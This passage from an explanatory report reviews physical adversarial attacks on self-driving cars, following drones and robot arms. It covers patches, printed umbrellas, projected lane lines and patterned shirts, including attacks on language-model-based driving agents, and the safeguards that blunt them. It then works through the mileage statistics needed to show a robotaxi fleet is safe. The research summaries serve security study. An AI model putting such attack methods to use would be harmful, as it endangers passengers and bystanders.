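These figures are calculated from measured rates on the strong assumption that each moment is independent. If a pattern that fools the network at one moment nearly always fools it at the next, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment will still work close to 90% of the time over many moments. The rooftop tests look more like this than like independent trials, because every combination either always worked or never did.

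Sign memory also does not explain which cars resisted the attacks, because the only car without it withstood all of them and the only car they fooled had it. The researchers describe memory as one possible major factor, and a test of four cars cannot support a much stronger claim.

The asymmetry is partly good for safety, because a car that stops for an imaginary stop sign risks being hit from behind, which is usually less deadly than driving into crossing traffic, as it might if it ignored a real sign. An imaginary speed limit could be worse if it made the car speed up.

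### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Tracking and memory are two of several steps that can stop an error from changing what the car does. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and identifies what each attack needs to affect the vehicle's movement. A doctored traffic sign changes a car's behaviour only if it fools the camera in practically every frame, the sign matters in that situation, and the car has no map that contradicts the camera. Many attacks that remove an obstacle from one sensor's data work only if the car relies on that sensor when its sensors disagree.

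Later steps can also make an error worse. A fake object needs to appear very close to make a car brake hard, and attackers struggle to place lidar points within five metres of a modern sensor. But if the attacker creates a ghost vehicle farther away and keeps it moving, the same tracker that protects a car from a flickering stop sign can turn patchy detections into a continuous object. Prediction software then extends the ghost's path until it crosses the car's own, and the planner brakes. The reviewers judge that existing lidar techniques could achieve this.

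The review shows what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Two experts independently drew a diagram for each attack and then resolved their differences. They assumed a car with separate modules and left out end-to-end driving, although the industry has been moving towards it.

### Driving without a separate tracker

An end-to-end network has no separate tracker that counts frames. It may have learned to carry information from one frame to the next, but nobody has set a rule such as "drop the sign after six misses". End-to-end networks may therefore lack the protection that saved the simulated car in 2023.

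Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for software that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, all relied on cameras, not lidar. The attacker had full knowledge of each program's network but no access to its other parts, and could only place a fixed printed patch in the scene.

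Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. A patch of random noise, tested on TCP, did not stop the car. On TCP and NEAT, patches designed to steer the car out of its lane or past a turn fooled the network into aiming in the wrong direction, but the steering command hardly changed. In both programs, a rule compares the network's path with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point.

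The researchers then replaced the network's aim with a constant left turn, the most any attack on the network could achieve, and the car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off TCP's rule, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT kept to its turn even without its rule, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering. GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

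A simple rule outside the network protected the steering, but nothing comparable protected against stopping. This makes sense because a car often has good reason to stop, and a GPS route can't be used to tell when it does. The tests covered only two stretches of road, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which would make the attack easier than outdoors.

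A more capable attack overcame TCP's resistance to steering. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vehicle driving ahead of the target, with a screen on its back that could change its picture as the target responded. In simulation, the attack brought the target to a destination the attacker had chosen on 34 of 39 routes, both with TCP and with SimLingo, a program that includes a language model. The attack worked less often on longer routes, succeeding on 10 of the 13 routes with three junctions for each program.

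The two studies used different versions of the simulator, so their results for TCP aren't strictly comparable. Still, a vehicle ahead can keep correcting its influence on the car, whereas a fixed patch can work only briefly as the car passes. The diverted cars mostly drove normally and ran no red lights. The danger was that a passenger might end up somewhere unsafe, which a check for collisions would not catch. Sun and colleagues also report success with small model cars indoors.

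### How long the error has to last

If end-to-end networks had no protection against brief errors, a few wrong outputs should be enough to change how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on SimLingo. The researchers dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with a picture of a red flower, altered so that a detector would mistake it for a stop sign. SimLingo produces text about what it detects, so the researchers could compare that text with its driving.

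When one pedestrian wearing the picture stood at a junction, SimLingo reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 when the pedestrian wore ordinary clothes. But the car never came to a full stop for the imaginary sign in ten runs. It also didn't stop in any of the ten runs with two stationary pedestrians, each wearing half the picture. When the two walked along the pavement at roughly the car's speed, so that the picture stayed in view, the car stopped in five runs out of ten.

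This is a clear case of an attack that succeeded against the model but not against the whole system, in a program with no separate tracker, but it is weaker evidence about adversarial examples. Two walking pedestrians wearing an unaltered picture of the flower stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in ordinary clothes stopped it in one out of ten. With so few runs, a gap at least as large as that between five stops and three would arise by chance about two times in three. The movement clearly mattered, but the altered pattern may have added little to the effect of a red flower that already resembled a stop sign.

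The researchers had trouble finding a program to attack. They tried 27 high-performing programs from the CARLA competition, and only SimLingo stopped for stop signs as expected. The competition's penalty for running a stop sign is small, so the other programs may have learned to give stopping low priority. Results from such programs provide some evidence of how errors spread through end-to-end networks, but the programs are poor stand-ins for a commercial car.

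Other end-to-end networks have made worse mistakes than an unnecessary stop. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches placed in scenes from recorded drives led several end-to-end planners to choose paths that ended in frontal collisions. In a test on one drive, none of the paths left the road or went the wrong way, but the collisions matter more, since a planner can stay in its lane and still hit the car in front. The planner that held up best had trained on deliberately varied images. Its driving score fell by 10.2%, and it remained highly vulnerable to changes made directly to the image files.

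*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that produces written reasoning along with a path. The altered inputs often caused new failures, especially in the older version, but they sometimes reduced a particular type of incident by pushing a car that was already going wrong into a different mistake. A large error in the planned path was therefore an unreliable sign of a dangerous drive, and only closed-loop tests could show whether the drive was dangerous.

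### From simulators to small cars

Simulators leave out much that could help or hinder an attack, such as glare and worn brakes, and full-size tests are expensive and dangerous. Small robot cars are a compromise between the two. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used one that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A network used images from a single camera to predict a point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller steered towards that point. They ran each type of attack ten times, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

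False lane lines projected on the floor shifted the steering command by 0.27 on average, on the car's own steering scale. Altering the image inside the computer with a multi-step gradient method shifted it by 0.42, and overwriting the network's output shifted it by 0.72. Only the projected lines count as a physical attack, because the other two methods require breaking into the car's computer. Computing the image alterations on board also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so part of their effect may have come from slower processing rather than a fooled network.

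The experiment confirms that a false marking can change how a physical car steers when the network controls the steering directly. This was an easy test for the attack, because the car had no second sensor, map or rule that could overrule the network. The experiment also showed only a shift in steering on an indoor track, not a collision.

### What protects a car, and what that means for driverless taxis

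End-to-end driving removes the tracker's explicit rule for ignoring short gaps, but not the other safeguards. A GPS rule stopped the steering attacks on TCP and NEAT, and SimLingo drove past nonexistent stop signs that appeared in its own text output. In these cases, as with the tracker and the sign memory, something outlasted or overruled the network's mistake. Attackers did best where no such safeguard existed, as with patches that stopped the car, or where they could sustain the attack for long enough.

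Premise 3 is therefore true for some vehicles and attacks and false for others, and we can't tell which from a high model-level success rate. The answer can also change with a software update. A manufacturer that replaces a tracker with a learned network, or stops using a map to save money, may remove a protection that nobody had listed as a defence against attacks.

None of these experiments attacked a working driverless taxi. The newest ones mostly concern research programs that use cameras alone, and *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) covers only camera-based systems to keep the comparison fair. Waymo's cars also have lidar and software that checks the planned path. If a patterned shirt hid a pedestrian from the cameras, that software could still reject the path because of the lidar data. But it would have no basis for rejecting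 a path through an empty junction with a hidden stop sign, unless the map recorded the sign. It would probably also accept an unnecessary stop in the middle of a fast road, since self-driving cars are supposed to stop when the situation is uncertain.

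## Whether driving is harder to make safe than other robot tasks

A car that stops for no reason on a fast road can cause a crash, while a factory arm that stops for no reason usually just reduces output. Because of differences like this, many engineers consider driving one of the hardest robot tasks to make safe. If they are right, attacks that endanger cars may be much less serious for other robots.

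### The case for driving, and the objections

Cars drive in places that nobody fully controls, while other autonomous vehicles generally work in "tightly controlled environments", according to The Next Web (2021). In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected unusual situations to delay fully driverless cars for "a very long time". Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say the root cause of the safety problem is that dangerous events are rare and occur in surroundings that can vary in many ways.

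Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to foresee. A network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples. Let ρ be the share of examples that contain useful information about danger. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng prove that

variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the useful ones

where variance measures how much the average correction scatters by chance. If one example in a million is useful, the uneventful driving makes the variance at least a million times larger.

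Fleets of cars collect vast amounts of data, which helps more than the number of crashes suggests, because a network can also learn from near misses (Liu and Feng). One solution Liu and Feng propose is to pick out the useful events and train on those, though they warn that such events are hard to define. Roads are also more predictable than they look, since companies map them in advance and most traffic follows rules. But people can override those rules. For example, a police officer may wave cars through a red light or into an unusual lane, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails*. Liu and Feng also find the problem of rare events outside driving, in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

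Other road users make driving harder because a car has to predict what they will do. Brooks argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* that self-driving cars would be "pariahs" and that their owners would "act obnoxiously". In Semiconductor Engineering's *people vs self driving cars*, Ty Garibay, an adviser to the chip-design company ArterisIP, said that robots in factories may not have this problem "because people are paid to work with robots". He was right that pedestrians have no training and no duty to cooperate. He also could not see how autonomous vehicles would work in cities, which was too pessimistic, since they now carry passengers in several.

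Speed matters because a car can't stop instantly. Under hard braking, a car that can stop within 15 metres from 30 mph needs about 82 metres from 70 mph. Still, a car can usually slow down when its software is uncertain, and once stopped it stays upright without power. Developers rely on this when they design driverless cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" if they can't safely continue, for example by pulling over and turning on the hazard lights.

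Tandon and colleagues reviewed public reports of cases in which stopping caused trouble. One car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in traffic lanes in one neighbourhood and could not clear the road. The researchers conclude that in complex emergencies "stopping is not equivalent to safety". Because they looked only for cases where stopping caused trouble, we can't tell from their list how often it prevented a crash. The problem isn't limited to cars, since the list also includes a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire truck.

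Driving also depends on learned perception. Liu and Feng note that missing a dangerous situation could be fatal, while too many false alarms make a car overcautious. Older safety engineering "could rely on a human as the final safety guard", according to *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (2024), but a driverless taxi has no such guard. Lidar, maps and checks on the planned path reduce the car's dependence on any one neural network but don't remove it.

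Finally, human drivers set a high standard, with roughly one death per 100 million miles. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that self-driving took so long because "the cost of failure is too high". He described progress as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and each further nine takes the same again. Human drivers are at about eight nines, measured by the share of miles driven without a death.

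The simplest argument against driving being unusually hard to make safe is that driverless services already operate. Sun and colleagues list Waymo's taxis, Baidu's Apollo Go taxis outside the US, and Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas. Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that no Level 4 cars were commercially available, mainly because of poor safety, so that obstacle was less lasting than it looked. However, the companies chose where their vehicles would drive, and years of heavy investment came first. The services show that the task is feasible under set conditions, but it could still be very hard.

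Karpathy also gave a reason to doubt that driving is the hardest task when he called it "almost like a single vertical", meaning one narrow line of work among thousands. He was comparing driving with software engineering, but the same contrast applies to a home robot that has to cook, clean and pick up toys from the stairs.

### How other robots compare

The table compares typical machines of each kind. Individual products differ, and "learned perception" here means how far safety depends on it.

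| Robot | Surroundings | Energy | Bystanders | Safe stop | Human supervision | Learned perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Public roads | Very high | Many, untrained | Usually, but not in fast traffic | Remote, on request | High |
| Small camera drone | Open air | Low | Few, untrained | Must hover or land | Pilot, often nearby | High when following someone |
| Fenced industrial arm | Fixed cell | High | None while running | Yes | Trained staff outside | Very low |
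| Collaborative arm | Shared workplace | Limited by design | Trained co-workers | Usually | Trained staff nearby | Usually low |
| Surgical robot | Operating theatre | Low, but inside a body | Patient and staff | Surgeon must take over | Constant | Usually low |
| Home or humanoid robot | Varied, cluttered rooms | Moderate | Children, visitors | Not if it falls over | Owner or remote operator | High |

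Cars differ most from other robots in how much energy they carry. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has a kinetic energy (½mv²) of about 180,000 joules. A 250-gram drone flying at 5 metres per second has about 3 joules. A 70-kilogram humanoid robot whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres in a fall releases about 480 joules, far less than the car but enough to hurt somebody badly.

A walking robot is harder to make safe than a car in one respect, because cutting its power can make it fall over. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks discusses the problems that engineers must still solve before people can safely be near walking humanoids. Robotics and Automation News (2025) summarises his reasoning that a fall can be dangerous because full-size humanoids are stiff and use a lot of energy to keep their balance. Scientific American quotes his advice to stay at least three metres away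 from one, which would be impossible in most kitchens.

Stopping is a different problem for a surgical robot, because its instruments may be inside a patient. But most of these robots copy a surgeon's hand movements, so a person is already in control and can respond.

Some other robot tasks are harder than driving in certain ways. Homes are more varied than roads, and drones and walking robots have more trouble stopping safely. Driverless cars stand out because they combine very high energy with untrained bystanders and nobody watching continuously. A strong humanoid working unsupervised in a family home could come close to that combination, and it would have a much wider range of tasks.

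### Attacks on drones

A drone that follows a person makes a good target because it uses its camera image directly to set its distance from them. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked such drones with a printed umbrella. The drone's software draws a box around the person and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A person's height in the image is roughly inversely proportional to their distance from the camera, so if the umbrella makes the software draw a shorter box around something else, the drone moves closer until its distance has shrunk in the same proportion. If the box is half as tall, a drone that started 12 metres away ends up at six.

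The two best umbrellas, designed with full knowledge of the tracking network, reduced the distance to under half a metre in every trial. For safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand in these trials, instead of letting it fly, until the box had regained its original size.

The researchers then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their software worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within nine metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 are much lighter and follow from about two metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter drones don't check the tracker's state.

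Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looks like a small standing person. It scored 42.0% on the research network it was designed for, slightly less than the 46.3% for umbrellas printed with an ordinary photo of the target. The flights show that the drones are vulnerable, but an unoptimised picture of a person might have had much of the same effect.

Other experiments drew drones away from their targets. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), a small drone that was supposed to follow a person instead followed another drone carrying a printed patch. The person could get the drone to follow them again, and drag on the patch slowed the attacking drone. *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. In 60% of in-flight trials on an industrial drone whose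 software is not public, the drone switched to a different target.

### Attacks on robot arms

Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction (such as "put the bottle in the pot") into movements. Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the robot fails to complete its task, which is often easy to cause in simulation. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) reported average failure rates of up to 100%. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Xu, Koh and colleagues also raised failure rates substantially without knowing the model's design or which arm it controlled.

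These robots often fail even without an attack, so results under attack need to be compared with the normal failure rate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested the model OpenVLA on simulated tasks such as moving bowls and opening drawers. The model failed 23.5% of the time in an unaltered scene and 39.5% with a harmless patch in view, so some of the damage in a typical patch experiment may come from the presence of an unfamiliar object. An optimised patch raised the failure rate to 100% when the attacker knew the model, and to 86% when the attacker could observe only the movements it produced. The 86% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because designing each patch took about 205,000 queries to the model, which someone just walking past a robot couldn't make.

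Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, restricted the attacker in another way, by letting it see only the first part of each run and then requiring it to use a single fixed patch for the rest. The attacker still needed information from inside the model. After the attacker had seen 30 frames, the attack made OpenVLA fail 81% of simulated tasks on average. Short, tightly constrained movements were harder to disrupt because the robot had time to correct small deviations.

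*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) used a patterned ball with a three-centimetre radius. The researchers designed one pattern against two models, RDT and Pi0, by repeatedly changing it in a simulator and keeping the changes that made the robot do worse. In simulated scenes without clutter, the ball reduced average task success by 32 percentage points for RDT and 40 for Pi0.

Both teams also tested real arms:

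| Robot and model | Task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| ROKAE arm, OpenVLA | Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |
| Aloha two-arm robot, RDT | Average of five tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Aloha two-arm robot, Pi0 | Average of five tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% |

The ROKAE results come from 50 trials per condition, so chance can't explain such large drops. But both teams compared the attack with an unaltered scene, not with a harmless patch or ball in the same position. The simulated control suggests that this comparison inflates the effect somewhat.

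### Does the four-premise argument carry over?

The first two premises, that crafted inputs fool the networks and that people can make such inputs physically, hold for drones and robot arms as well as for cars. The evidence for the third, that a fooled network leads to dangerous motion, is weaker for cars. Physical attacks changed what the drones and arms did far more reliably than the same kind of attack changed what commercial cars displayed, and doctored signs rarely worked on the cars. One likely reason is that an arm controlled by a single network may have no map, tracker or second sensor to correct its errors. Another is that the arm researchers had access to the models, whereas the car researchers had to guess how the models worked.

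However, a robot can fail at a task without endangering anyone. In a demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real Franka arm froze when a printed patch came into view and resumed when someone removed it. For most arms, freezing is the safe response. The same kind of patch also made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have, and a strong arm doing that could hurt someone in its way. The paper gives no success rate for the real arm.

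None of these studies measured injury, and the drones that crashed were very light. The studies support the third premise in the sense that attacks can control a robot's motion. Whether that motion is dangerous depends on how much energy the robot has, who is nearby, and what else could stop it.

How well the fourth premise, about likelihood, holds also depends on the robot. Someone being followed by a stranger's drone has an obvious reason to disable it, and Xie and colleagues note that such an "attacker" may be acting in self-defence. It is harder to think of a reason to disrupt a kitchen robot by putting a patterned ball on somebody's counter.

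### Safety without recognition

A welding arm might work inside a cage with one opening, where workers load parts. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts, guards the opening. When anything blocks a beam, a circuit stops the arm. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.8 metres before it stops, so the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach.

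If someone completely fooled the camera network that the arm uses to find parts, the arm might weld the wrong place or smash a part, but it would still stop when a worker walked through the light curtain. The curtain doesn't have to recognise a person, so a pattern on the worker's clothes can't fool it. It can still fail in more ordinary ways, such as when somebody bypasses it to save time or restarts the arm while a colleague is inside the cage.

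A robot that carries supplies along a hospital corridor at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 0.75 metres to stop. But if it detects people only with a neural network that processes camera images, an attacker who fools that network removes the only protection people have. If a pattern on a coat hides the wearer from the network, the robot won't brake for them.

The designer could add a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything is less than a metre ahead. This works because the robot is slow, so the area it has to keep clear is small and usually empty. A car at 30 mph would have to keep at least 15 metres clear, and on a busy street there is nearly always something within that distance, such as the car in front. A guard that stopped for everything would leave the car unable to drive. A useful guard has to work out which objects are in the way and where they are going,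 so it also needs tracking and prediction.

Perhaps the best argument that driving is unusually hard to make safe is that cars can only partly rely on a simple guard that doesn't depend on recognition, while slow robots can often use one.

Simple guards also have weaknesses. The hospital robot's scanner relies on reflected laser light, as lidar does, so an attack like the one Cao and colleagues used to remove pedestrians from lidar data might work on it without fooling any neural network. The hospital corridor is open to visitors, whereas someone would have to get into the factory to attack the welding arm.

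## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A technician can check a light curtain by blocking its beams, but no such check exists for a driverless car, which has to respond to whatever turns up on the road. People therefore usually judge the car's safety by how far it has driven and how often it has crashed. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how rare the crashes are.

### What a perfect record proves

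Suppose a fleet has fatal accidents at an unknown average rate of λ deaths per mile, that this rate never changes, and that one death makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of no deaths at all is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

If the death rate λ were high, a long record without a death would be very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a record of n miles without a death would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n. A record of 100 million miles without a death rules out, at 95% confidence, rates above about three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate for American drivers.

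RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock made this calculation famous in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The required distance has hardly changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of 272 million miles. NHTSA's estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99, which would raise the distance to 303 million. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for those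 six months, or 267 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) by June 2026, and says it still can't draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

Each death raises the limit. With one death, the limit is the rate λ at which a fleet driving n miles would have a 5% chance of one death or none, so e^(−λn)(1 + λn) = 0.05 and λn = 4.74.

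| Deaths in n miles | 95% upper limit | Miles needed to rule out a rate above 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 270 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 430 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 570 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 700 million |

(This treats each death as a separate event, although one crash can kill several people.)

The RAND calculation also counts only the miles driven and ignores what engineers know about a car before it first drives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes that knowledge. Suppose design checks and simulation justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the other 10% is the chance that the car is slightly worse than a human. Such a car would still drive 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, while the much safer car would almost always do so.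 Driving that far without a death therefore cuts the 10% doubt to about 5%, so the company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

With only 10% confidence at the start, the same method requires 476 million miles. Strong initial confidence can also increase the miles needed. If one death occurs, this method takes 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90% initial confidence. The 4.74/n rule gives about 1.15 billion. A death would be unlikely if the car were 100 times safer than a human driver, so it counts heavily against that initial belief.

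### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

Even cars that are safer than human drivers would often fail a test that allows no deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, and would have none only 9% of the time. A fleet with a rate 80% below the human rate would have none 55% of the time.

The alternative is to count deaths as they happen and compare the totals. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with a fleet that is 20% safer. But chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, about 6.6. To be 95% confident of an improvement, the gap has to be at least 1.645 times that, or 10.8 deaths. The expected gap is 11, so even after 5 billion miles the safer fleet has only about an even chance of showing a gap that large.

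For an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 11 billion miles:

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of passing at 80%. Because the gap between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the distance. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

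### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they give answers sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances using US figures for 2013:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
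| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Airbag deployments are also a useful measure, because only a fairly hard crash sets one off. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 1.6 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, so a fleet could show that its rate is no higher by driving 1.9 million miles without one. Large differences take fewer miles to detect than small ones. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity collisions.

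In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list soon after the RAND report came out, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and self-driving cars will still have them.

This works only if crashes without a human driver are no more likely to kill:

death rate = rate of injury crashes × average deaths per injury crash

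If a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, it also has fewer deaths unless its remaining injury crashes are at least five times as deadly. That seems unlikely, because the cars don't speed and have no drunk drivers, so a large reduction in injuries is good evidence, though not proof, that deaths have fallen too. A car that rarely makes mistakes but fails to brake at all when it does could injure few people and kill a high share of them, especially if they are pedestrians, who have no seat belts to protect them.

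*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) calls crashes, injuries and deaths lagging measures, because they record harm that has already happened. Leading measures record behaviour that should predict harm, such as breaking traffic rules or driving too close to other vehicles. This data accumulates faster, but someone has to show that it predicts crashes. One popular leading measure, the number of times a human tester takes over from the software, is especially weak. Companies count these takeovers differently, human driving has no equivalent, and a company can improve its figure by telling testers to intervene less.

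### Building the human benchmark

The comparison also depends on the human crash rate, or human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock used a national rate of 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 3.77 per million, nearly five times as high. The two rates measure different things on different roads, so using the wrong one could make a company's cars look much better or worse than they are.

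Waymo estimates how often human drivers crash from police crash records and traffic data for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Human drivers are in an estimated 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, but 6.71 in San Francisco. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

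People don't report every crash to the police, whereas companies must report even minor collisions of driverless cars to NHTSA. To correct for this, Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that police records omit 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human benchmark by 47% (1/0.68 = 1.47). Waymo acknowledges that the missing share may differ between cities. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they should.

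Crashes are also easy to confuse with crashed vehicles. Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the second figure. Compared with the first, a robotaxi that crashed as often as the average car would seem to crash over 70% more often.

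The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average shows that replacing today's drivers would prevent crashes, but it doesn't show that the car drives better than a careful person. When Waymo tests how well its cars avoid collisions, it compares them with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so their actual crash rate can't be calculated. Insurance data do allow a comparison with people in newer cars, which have better safety features. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), using that comparison lowered Waymo's estimated reduction in bodily injury claims only from 92% to 90%.

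The safety engineer Philip Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick, for example by counting only crashes that were mostly the car's fault. Many companies don't publish their mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead. That method covers every company that reports crashes, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash less often than people do.

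### When crashes share a cause

The Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. A car may enter conditions that make a series of mistakes likely, or one error may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. Cars in a fleet also share their software, so a fault can endanger people on many more streets than one bad human driver would. Waymo, for example, recalled more than 3,000 cars because of a fault in how they stopped for school buses.

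Suppose fatal failures come in bursts that kill k people on average. If a fleet drives n miles without a fatal failure, the upper bound on the rate of bursts is 3/n per mile, so the upper bound on the rate of deaths is 3k/n. With three deaths per burst, the fleet would have to drive 825 million miles without a fatal failure, instead of 275 million, to establish the same bound on deaths.

Salako and Zhao also found that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is because a car that fails in rare bursts has the same perfect record as a very safe car until the first burst.

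### When the roads change

Waymo's figures for human drivers and robotaxis come from cities with hardly any snow, so they are poor evidence about winter in Minneapolis. But some of the old evidence is still useful when conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked out how much of it to keep, using the example of a car that goes from winter to summer driving in the same city.

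In one example, hazardous situations were assumed to make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the calculation therefore used 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. As evidence of safety in summer, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted as much as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving added less and less, because it couldn't remove the doubt about whether summer was as safe. A company moving from summer to winter would have a much weaker case for using its old miles.

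### Do old miles count for new software?

Robotaxi companies update their software often, so a record of hundreds of millions of miles usually covers many versions. Engineers disagree about how much of that record applies to the latest version.

Chambers (2016), in the same mailing-list discussion as Bishop, took the strictest view, that changing one line of code invalidates any claim based on past use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires test miles to come from the same version. It argues that old data are especially hard to reuse for machine learning, because nobody can explain exactly what the models do. A little retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

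Koopman makes the milder claim that each update "potentially invalidates" earlier experience. Strigini (2025), who worked with Zhao on the 2020 paper, agreed with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume the car doesn't change, but argued that the RAND calculation is still useful. A company that hasn't driven far enough to support its claim even under the best possible conditions certainly hasn't driven far enough under real ones.

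Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that if the count restarted at every update, a company might never build up enough miles to measure anything. If it restarted only at major updates, somebody would have to decide what counted as major, and the company would have an interest in the answer. They suggest a moving average that gives recent driving more weight:

new average = W × latest crash rate + (1 − W) × previous average

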